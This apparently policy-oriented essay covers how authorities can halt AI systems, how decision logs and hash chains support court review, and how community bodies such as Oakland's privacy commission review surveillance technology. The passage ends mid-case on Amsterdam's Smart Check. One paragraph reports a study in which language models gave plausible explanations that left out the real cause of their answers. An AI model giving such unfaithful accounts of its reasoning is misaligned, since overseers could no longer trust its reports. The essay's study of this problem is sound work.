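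OMB, the White House budget office, set the rule for the US government's own AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The rule covers "high-impact" AI, which JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes as systems whose outputs materially affect rights, services, safety or sensitive federal resources. An agency must have a plan to discontinue such a system when it performs badly, and must stop using it if proper risk mitigation is impossible. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied.

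This is much closer to the European deployer's duty than to an order from outside. The agency decides whether its own system has failed, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary. Agencies must report their waivers publicly, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, so journalists and members of Congress can at least ask about them.

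Financial regulators faced fast automated systems earlier. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. A broker must have controls that automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must manage these controls directly and exclusively, with narrow exceptions, so a customer with a runaway trading program cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls meet the rule.

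The rule relies on automatic checks because modern trading moves too fast for an official to notice a problem in time. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later penalised the firm for inadequate controls. A company that rents out an AI model could similarly cap how much its customers' agents may do in an hour. But this approach only catches faults that show up in numbers the software can check, such as a burst of enormous orders. A limit on volume would not have blocked the clinic's renewal of spironolactone, which looked like any other renewal.

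### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule is to halt a system when the harm that a day's halt would prevent on average exceeds the benefit that people would lose that day. If p is the probability that the suspected fault is real, h is the harm it does each day if it is real, and c is the benefit that people lose for each day without the system, the rule is to halt when p × h exceeds c. This means the authority must think the probability of a real fault is greater than c divided by h before it halts the system.

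Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 clinics use the renewal software and the authority hears of several patients with dangerously high potassium. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the software is at fault. If so, the software is putting four people a day in hospital, and the authority values the harm to each at $50,000, or $200,000 a day in total. Without the software, renewals pile up and some patients miss doses, at a cost of $100,000 a day. The expected harm from leaving the software on is 30 per cent of $200,000, or $60,000 a day, so it should keep running unless the authority becomes more than 50 per cent sure that it is at fault.

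| Situation (all figures invented) | p | h per day | p × h | c per day | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal software, no fallback | 0.3 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Pharmacists can supply a week's drugs | 0.3 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| No fallback, but the halt covers only drugs that affect potassium | 0.3 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Benefits software underpays people, who can mostly be repaid | 0.3 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 | No |

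With a fallback in place, the authority can be less certain before it halts the system. If pharmacists can hand out a week's supply while doctors work through the requests, c drops to $20,000 and the authority needs to be only 10 per cent sure. But pharmacists cannot arrange this on the day of the halt. A clinic that dismisses the staff who used to handle renewals makes its software harder to stop, because its patients then have no other way to get them. An authority could prevent that by requiring a working fallback as a condition of use.

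A narrower halt has a similar effect. If a tenth of renewals are for drugs that affect potassium, pausing only those might cost $10,000 a day and still prevent all the harm. On these figures, it does more good than a full halt during which pharmacists help. But the authority has to know where the fault lies, and it may not know that early in an investigation.

The last row shows why it matters whether harm can be undone. Suppose benefits software underpays claimants by $200,000 a day, and the agency can later repair 90 per cent of the damage with back pay. Only $20,000 counts as lasting harm, so the agency can keep the software running while it investigates. If the agency could repair none of the damage, h would be $200,000 and the authority should halt the software. Real cases are less clear-cut, since back pay does not return a home to someone evicted for missing the rent. A halt can also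 do permanent harm, for example if it leaves a patient without a heart drug.

The estimate of p should also change as evidence comes in. If engineers rechecked a thousand old renewals and found nothing wrong, p might fall from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. With pharmacists standing by, that would be below the 10 per cent threshold, so the authority should let the software restart. This is a good reason to make halt orders short and renewable.

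The rule doesn't account for who is affected. A few patients suffer the harm in h, while the inconvenience in c is spread over thousands of people, and many would give more weight to a serious injury than to small delays that add up to the same total. The provider usually knows the most about p but has a strong incentive to understate it.

### Limits on the power

Critics expect regulators to halt too much. Sam Peltzman's study of American drug approvals, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), argued that stricter rules had harmed patients more by reducing the number of new drugs than they had helped by keeping out bad ones. Officials have reason to be strict, because people blame them for a dangerous product that got through, but patients rarely know about a drug they never received. Officials may face the opposite pressure with a system already in use, because its users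 notice at once when it stops.

California's experience with driverless cars fits that second pattern. Until 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke the rules, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV had acted against only two companies. In 2023, it had to ask one of them, Cruise, to halve its fleet voluntarily after a series of disruptive incidents. Two companies are too few to prove that the DMV held back because its only penalties were so severe, but the request to Cruise suggests that it wanted a milder option.

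The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new powers to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. The DMV can also restrict hours or require a human in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem. Graduated orders like these do less harm if they are mistaken, so an authority can reasonably issue them on weaker evidence. They also let most people who depend on the service keep using it.

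The same regulations include an even more limited stop order. During a fire or similar emergency, local officials can send a company an electronic map of an area to avoid, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies can respond that quickly because the order is narrow and temporary, and because they must be ready to receive it.

The police can supply evidence for larger restrictions. Since July 2026, California officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the officer reports a clear danger of injury, the manufacturer has 24 hours to pass the notice to the DMV.

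Even a careful authority will sometimes be wrong, so the company needs a quick appeal. It is harder to decide whether the system should stay off during that appeal. Under the 2024 text of California's rules, this depended on urgency. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* required 30 days' written notice for an ordinary suspension. If the company asked for a hearing and the DMV had not reached a decision by the end of the notice, the cars could keep running until it did. An immediate suspension stayed in force during the appeal, but the company was entitled to a hearing within 21 days of its request, where it had to show why the suspension should not continue.

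This division is sensible. In an emergency, the expected harm (p × h) is high, so the authority should be able to stop the system before the legal arguments are settled. Making the company prove its case also addresses the problem that the company holds most of the evidence.

The European procedure gives less protection to a company that the authority has wronged. After a national authority imposes a provisional ban or recall, other EU countries and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the measure as justified. If someone does, the Commission has up to six months from the original notification to decide. The company can also go to court, but a small provider might lose all its customers before it wins. By contrast, urgent measures that a data-protection authority takes on its own territory under the GDPR can last no more than three months without a further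 decision.

Political misuse is harder to guard against. A government could halt a chatbot that embarrassed it and cite safety as the reason, or shut out a foreign system to help a domestic one. Clear legal grounds, published reasons and independent courts make such misuse riskier for officials. The AI Office, for example, must publish its decisions against companies under its new powers and name the parties. But stop powers need some flexibility, since nobody can list every fault in advance. California's DMV can act for "any other reason" that gives it good cause to find an unreasonable risk, and a dishonest official could interpret that wording very broadly.

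An official acting in bad faith can also use another law with weaker safeguards. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models. Whatever the merits of that decision, a government that can already halt AI systems this way does not need a new safety authority to abuse its power. A dedicated procedure with stated grounds and a prompt hearing would at least make it harder for officials to claim they had no other way to act.

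## The case for records that courts and affected people can use

A halt order comes too late for people whom an AI system has already harmed. They need someone to establish what happened and who should pay. Supporters of better records argue that courts and ombudsmen can already do this under the ordinary law of contract, negligence and discrimination, but usually lack evidence of what the system did and who chose to rely on it.

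In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$800. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal could decide the case without a law specific to AI, but it needed to know what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and he had kept a screenshot.

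Many people affected by an AI system never interact with it, so they have nothing to screenshot and depend on records that the provider or deployer keeps.

### What a record of one decision contains

Suppose a bank has an AI agent that checks loan accounts overnight and can freeze them. On 9 March it freezes the personal credit line of a customer, Ms Novak, who has €6,000 left to draw. She finds out two days later, when her boiler breaks and she cannot draw the money to replace it. A usable record of the freeze would contain eight things.

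| Item | Entry for Ms Novak's account | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Agent release 4.2, on the provider's January model | Which software acted, and who supplied it |
| Input | February payment marked "not received" | Whether the facts were right |
| Retrieved sources | Arrears policy, version 6 | Which rules the agent applied |
| Instructions | Apply the arrears policy to every overdue account | What the bank asked for |
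| Permissions | May freeze without approval until 28 February; granted by the head of lending | Whether anyone had authorised the freeze |
| Output | "Freeze: one payment missed"; account system confirms the freeze | What the agent decided and what then happened |
| Human action | Duty officer opens the alert at 08:31 and closes it four seconds later | Who could have intervened |
| Time | 9 March, 02:14 | The order of events |

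The record has to preserve the sources as the agent read them. A link to the bank's arrears policy would lead a later investigator to the current text, which may differ.

Permissions matter more for agents than for software that only gives advice. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that a series of authorised steps can lead to a result nobody approved. Because an agent may pass part of its task to another agent, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for a separate entry in the record at each handoff. They also distinguish a model's output from the agent's decision and the resulting action. An agent might issue a command to freeze an account and the account system might reject it, so the record needs the system's confirmation too.

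The entry on human action should name a person. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, what they had authority to decide and what was supposed to make them step in.

### Tracing a complaint

When Ms Novak complains, the investigator starts with her account number and the time of the freeze. The account system shows that the command came from the agent's login, so the investigator looks up the agent's record and finds its stated reason, which was one missed payment.

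Her bank statement shows that the payment left on 1 February. The payments team finds it in a holding account, where it went because it had an old reference number. So the agent's input was wrong.

The investigator then checks the policy. Version 7 replaced version 6 on 1 February and allows a freeze only after two missed payments and a phone call. The agent retrieved version 6 because nobody had updated its document index, so the freeze would have been wrong even if Ms Novak had missed the payment. The agent's permission to act without approval had also expired nine days earlier.

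To test whether the old policy made a difference, the investigator could run the same version of the agent on the same input many times with each policy, because language models can give different answers to the same input. If the agent froze the account in 98 of 100 runs with policy version 6 and in 1 of 100 with version 7 (invented figures), the old policy was almost certainly a cause. This test is possible only if the provider still has the January model.

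Ms Novak does not need most of this record to win. If her contract entitled her to draw the money while her payments were up to date, her bank statement may be enough. The record matters more for the bank's claim against the provider. If the provider had promised that the agent would stop when its permission expired, it might have to reimburse the bank. If a bank employee had entered the wrong expiry date, the bank would bear the loss. The record helps with the problem of many hands because it connects each contribution to an organisation and often to a person.

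A log is not enough on its own, though. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, consider a similar case, in which a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. They point out that a log shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another, so the bank would still have to interview its staff.

### Reviewability

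Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed a general version of this approach in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They call a process reviewable if its records let an outsider assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole, including the human choices in it. The idea comes from administrative law, under which judges review officials' decisions.

A judge cannot know what an official was thinking, so she asks whether the official had the power to decide, considered the relevant facts and followed the proper procedure. She could ask the same about the freeze, and the entries for permissions, input and policy would give her most of the answers. An explanation of the AI model would probably show, correctly, that the missed payment weighed heavily in its output, but it would leave out the expired permission and the outdated policy.

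The three authors want records from four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. Ms Novak's record covers only the decision-making stage. Papers from the commissioning stage might show that the bank bought the agent to save on phone calls to customers, which would make the missing call look less like an accident. Ojewale and colleagues likewise want the log to include approvals and waivers, along with who granted them and why.

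A language model's explanations of its own answers are a particularly poor substitute for records. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. The models are old, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can leave out the real cause.

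Discrimination is a harder case for reviewability. If the agent were quicker to freeze accounts in neighbourhoods where many immigrants live, each record might look proper on its own. A claimant would need to compare thousands of records, and probably to test how the model responds when only the address changes. Methods for explaining models would help with this, so courts will sometimes need them as well as records.

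### Making tampering visible

The bank keeps the record and may also be the defendant, so a court needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. Hash chaining is a common way to provide this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a second text with the same fingerprint.

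In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The software calculates the new entry's fingerprint from both its text and that earlier fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Three entries from the night of the freeze might look like this, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
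|---|---|---|
| 02:13 Agent reads arrears policy, version 6 | (start) | a41f |
| 02:14 Agent freezes account | a41f | 7c09 |
| 08:31 Officer closes alert | 7c09 | e2b6 |

Suppose a bank employee later changes "version 6" to "version 7" in the first entry. That entry's fingerprint becomes 93d0, but the second entry still contains the old one, a41f. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch.

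An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint and make a false chain look consistent. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending its latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as a timestamping service. If it sent e2b6 at nine that morning, a rewritten chain would end in a different fingerprint, which would expose the change. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about customers, so the bank can share it freely.

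Ojewale and colleagues have published a small open-source program that builds such a chain. They suggest outside timestamps as an option, but for a court these seem close to essential. According to the paper, checking the chain would reveal that someone had cut the log short, but a chain without its last few entries is still consistent. Only an outside copy of a missing entry's fingerprint would show that anything had been removed.

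Hash chaining also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. Records from a separate system can help reveal omissions. If the account system shows a freeze at 02:14 and the agent's log has no such entry, the log is incomplete.

### What EU law requires

EU law already contains many of the duties that supporters of records want, but several have yet to start.

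| Rule | What it requires | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected | Since 2 August 2026, but with little effect yet |
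| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisations must give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| Product Liability Directive | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A bank could arguably comply without recording which policy its agent read or when the agent's permission expired. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

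The minimum retention period is also short. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, and the European Commission describes the same duty for deployers. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. A person who learns of the harm after a year could find that the logs are gone. By contrast, American lenders must generally keep records of a credit application for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision.

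A regulator can sometimes prevent records from being lost. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, the AI Office can order a company it supervises to keep data and documents. Such an order helps only if the Office learns of the problem before the records are gone.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives people the right to have the deployer explain an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects the person. Its official start date has passed, but a deployer could argue that no system qualifies yet, because the EU postponed the rules that define those uses.

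Ms Novak might have trouble using Article 86 even after that. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The bank could describe its agent as a fraud tool, or say it merely administers existing accounts. The record of the agent's instructions would help her dispute either description.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Data-protection law is more useful to her today. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold the rest.

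An expert for the Austrian court thought the woman who was scored should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

According to the EU Court of Justice's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her only the algorithm is not an adequate explanation. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be more helpful.

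A bank could use the manual to describe how its agent normally works, but to explain what the agent actually did to Ms Novak's account, it needs the old policy and the wrong payment data. A right to an accurate explanation is therefore hard to satisfy without a record.

The right clearly applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If an officer had approved the freeze first, the bank could argue that a human made the decision. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), makes that argument harder. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A record that the officer spent four seconds on each case would help Ms Novak argue that the bank, too, drew strongly on an automated result.

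The EU may also narrow the right. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026. The Commission's original draft would let organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A bank might try to use that to refuse a request from a customer who is gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

### Disclosure and presumptions in product liability

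The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, goes further by penalising missing evidence. It treats software as a product, so a provider can be liable for a defect without having been careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

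Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that this has long been difficult because manufacturers know much more about their products than the people they injure do. The directive helps claimants in several steps, and the patient from the invented clinic could follow them if the renewal software were new enough for the directive to apply.

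She would show the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her outside laboratory result and the renewal that followed it. The court could then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the provider did not comply, the court would presume that the software was defective.

The court would also presume a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's preamble counts a lack of legally required logging as such a breach. This could make Article 12 much more powerful once it applies, which for AI in medical devices is in August 2028.

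Even with full disclosure, the software might be too complex for her to prove the defect or its link to her injury. If proof is excessively difficult and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence, so good logs can also protect a provider whose software worked properly.

The directive does not help Ms Novak, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data but not purely financial loss. It also applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so the patient would have to sue the clinic under ordinary negligence law. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence too, but in February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal.

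### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Detailed records create a privacy risk. The clinic's log would contain patients' diagnoses, and the bank's would show how many seconds each officer spent on an alert, which a manager could use to monitor staff. Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing digital fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the full text elsewhere under stricter access controls. The system would also log everyone who viewed the full text.

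Data-protection law sometimes requires deletion, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. If the chain holds only fingerprints of the documents, the bank can delete the full text and leave the chain intact. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy someone else kept is genuine, but it cannot restore a deleted document, so the bank should suspend deletion once a customer complains.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection than it first appears. Disclosing most of what went wrong in Ms Novak's case, such as the old policy and the expired permission, would reveal nothing about how the provider built its model. Where a trade secret is relevant, the Court of Justice requires the company to give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise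 a trade secret. The individual may still have to trust a judge's reading of evidence she cannot see, and the judge may need an expert to understand it.

Storing the records is cheap. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, roughly twenty pages of text, a bank whose agent makes a million decisions a day would produce about 18 terabytes a year. At ordinary cloud prices of around two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's records would cost about $400 a month. Connecting the agent, the account system and the provider's model so that their records fit together would cost far more. Ojewale and colleagues' program suggests that the basic logging needs little new code, but it is a demonstration, and they leave the question of how auditors and regulators would use such logs to future research.

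The cost of a lawsuit may be a bigger obstacle. Ms Novak might have lost €200, which is not worth a lawyer's fee. An ombudsman, however, could use the same record for free. Consumer groups can also bring collective actions in the EU, including over breaches of the AI Act. A searchable log would make such an action easier, because searching for every freeze based on version 6 of the policy would find the other customers with the same problem, many of whom may never have complained.

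## The case for review by the communities affected

A court can decide whether a welfare office broke the law when its software singled somebody out for investigation, but usually not whether the office should use such software at all. Supporters of community review think the people affected by an AI system should have a say in whether it is used, even if it has not yet harmed them.

### The democratic argument

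Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), argues that data scientists, standards bodies and other experts settle most questions about AI among themselves. They work on how to make a system fair or accurate, but mostly ignore whether anyone should use AI for a task such as child protection, a question that expertise does not answer. Although a doctor knows better than a patient whether a drug is safe to renew, a police data analyst has no special authority on how much privacy residents should give up to catch car thieves.

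At a minimum, Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants democratic control over governments' own AI. Citizens should know which systems the state uses, elected bodies should set the rules, and an authority independent of the executive should supervise their use. A more ambitious version would extend public control to private companies, for instance through citizens' assemblies. Most experience with public control comes from governments, because a city can attach conditions to what it buys.

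Bogiatzis-Gibbons concedes that it is hard to say exactly whom a system affects, and that public deliberation costs too much to use on thousands of minor algorithms. Any scheme therefore has to be limited to certain systems, and many American cities have chosen surveillance technology.

### Oakland's ordinance, step by step

In 2016 the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, began a campaign for local laws that would let residents decide, through their city councils, "if and how" surveillance technologies are used. Oakland, California, passed such a law in 2018. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) tightened it.

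Suppose the police want to buy automated licence-plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing cars in a database that officers can search. The purchase goes through six steps:

1. Before city staff seek money or invite proposals, they notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of residents, who puts the plan on the agenda of its next meeting.
2. Staff write an impact report and a use policy. The report covers how the technology works, what it costs, whether it might be biased, how it has performed elsewhere and why each alternative is inadequate. The policy sets out who may search the data, how long the city keeps it and who else may receive it.
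3. The commission reviews both documents and advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it takes longer than 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice.
4. The council takes up the proposal at a public meeting that the city has announced in advance.
5. To approve it, the council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
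6. Every year, staff report on how they used the technology, who received the data, what residents complained about and whether it achieved its purpose. The commission advises again, and the council upholds its approval or sets it aside. If it sets the approval aside, the city must stop using the technology.

Anyone can sue the city for breaking the ordinance or a use policy. A person whose data the city misused can recover at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The ordinance also bans predictive policing software and face recognition, so staff cannot choose to use them.

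Oakland's commission can only advise and cannot veto a purchase. The council can refuse approval and can reopen its decision each year. In Bovens's terms, the approval is control and the annual review is accountability.

### What the commission's advice achieved

Advice can change the terms of a purchase. The City of Oakland's *Sheng Thao works with Chief, Privacy Commission, and Council* describes an earlier dispute over license plate readers that ended in a compromise both the police chief and the Privacy Commission's chair welcomed.

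In 2025 the police asked for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose plate readers they already used, to keep 292 cameras running and add 40 with live video. The commission voted 4–2 against the contract in October because it worried about data sharing and doubted that the company would protect sensitive information, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025).

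More than 100 people signed up to speak when a council committee considered the contract in November, and most were opposed. The committee split 2–2. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported that the tie would keep the contract from reaching the full council. Four weeks later the full council approved it anyway, 7–1, after four hours of discussion, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) reported that Rowena Brown, who had voted against the contract in committee, voted for it.

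Critics of consultation say it lends legitimacy to decisions officials have already made. The Oakland vote fits that suspicion but does not prove it, since a council can listen to objections and still disagree with them. The ordinance at least made the council overrule its advisers in public.

It is also hard to say who spoke for Oakland. A hundred speakers are a tiny, self-selected part of a city of more than 400,000. Immigrant groups feared that federal agents would use the data, but Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists the local branch of the NAACP, a Black civil-rights organisation, and Chinatown business owners among the contract's supporters. The company had an interest in publicising this support, but these supporters are also part of the community.

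The commission is meant to be more representative, with a seat for each of the seven council districts, one at-large seat and one for the mayor. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows two district seats vacant a month before the Flock vote. One was for District 5, which includes Fruitvale, the centre of Oakland's Latino population.

The members who do serve have a lot to read. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for one meeting in June lists the police's plate-reader policy, a report on infrared cameras in helicopters and a report on livestream transmitters that the police had not used all year.

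### Councils that ended plate-reader contracts

At its annual review on 16 November 2026, San Diego's council voted 7–0 to withdraw the police's permission to use Flock's plate readers, which were attached to 500 streetlight cameras. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article republished by PANA, an immigrant-rights group.

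The same review had let the plate readers continue in 2025. Three council members who voted for the readers then had since changed their minds, two of them after learning that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic-violence victim while investigating an alleged relationship between the two. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) quotes the police as saying that their policy allowed such internal investigations. The council could decide that the policy itself allowed too much, whereas a court looking for a breach of the policy might have stopped once it found that the policy allowed the tracking.

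It did not turn against surveillance in general, and renewed its approval of dozens of other police technologies at the same meeting.

Other councils dropped Flock in the same months. Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 in August to stop using Flock's plate readers after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). Newburgh, New York, ended its contract in September after what Guerra calls months of emotional back and forth (2026, *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*). Albany, California, let its contract lapse that month and turned down a replacement with fewer cameras (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 in November not to renew after dozens of residents spoke against the company at a hearing (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

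In Cleveland, three of the four members present at a June 2026 committee hearing opposed extending the city's camera contract, but in July the council agreed to a shorter extension with limits on sharing data outside the city (WYSU, 2026). Public opposition seems to have improved the terms without ending the contract.

These cases cannot show that community review changed the outcome, because there is no comparison group. Cancelled contracts are more likely to make the news than routine renewals, and they are a small share of the total. Eight cities paused or cancelled contracts between the summer and November 2025, while Flock said it had signed 800 that year. The company was also being criticized nationwide over immigration enforcement, so some councils might have dropped it without a hearing. Fort Wayne and Columbia acted when their contracts came up for renewal, and a council can have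 that opportunity without a surveillance ordinance.

A better test would follow similar cities with and without an ordinance and count how often each changed or ended a surveillance programme. The comparison would still be imperfect, because cities that pass ordinances were probably already warier of surveillance. Finding out whether residents were better off without the cameras would also require figures on crime and data misuse, both from cities that kept the cameras and from cities that removed them.

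### Whether residents can judge technical claims

Existing studies of the ordinances mostly describe how they work, which is easier than measuring what they achieve. *New CCOPS on the Beat*, by the anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P. and the law firm Hogan Lovells, counted 15 such ordinances in early 2020 and found that they seemed to be giving the public more insight into police technology. A review of local surveillance laws in the legal-affairs publication Lawfare also found the procedures promising, but warned that vendors could use non-disclosure agreements to avoid scrutiny. Oakland's ordinance voids such agreements where they conflict with it.

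Residents can miss something important even when nobody is keeping it secret. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied Seattle's ordinance and found notable cases in which city staff did not recognise that a technology relied on algorithms. Residents can hardly ask about an algorithm's error rate if the impact report does not mention an algorithm. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) helps campaigners ask such questions, but campaigners still need truthful answers from somebody with access to the system.

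One solution is to put specialists on the panel. In 2019 West Midlands Police, in England, and the region's elected police commissioner set up an ethics committee to review the force's data projects. The committee publishes its minutes, but the chief constable does not have to follow its advice. In 2020 the committee considered a system for predicting who would commit serious gun or knife violence. The developers had found a coding error that made the predictions look far more accurate than they were, and the committee unanimously rejected their plan to continue, as Matt Burgess reported in *WIRED*.

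That decision was useful, but it depended on the developers admitting their mistake. Marion Oswald, who chaired the committee, argues in a 2022 article on the West Midlands model that policing also needs clear law and scientific standards. A committee that reviews projects can miss everyday use of general-purpose tools. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that an intelligence report on football fans had included a match that never took place, an error produced by Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

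Putting specialists on the panel makes it more like the expert forums that Bogiatzis-Gibbons criticises. A panel of laypeople could call expert witnesses instead, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that it must hear from experts who disagree with one another, or the experts will end up making the decision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, the experts and the people affected disagreed about a system for detecting welfare fraud, and the city then tried it on real applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

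When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors, and save €2.4 million a year.

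The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model that lets people see how it arrives at a score.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings failed to persuade it. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, writing that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but carried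 on.

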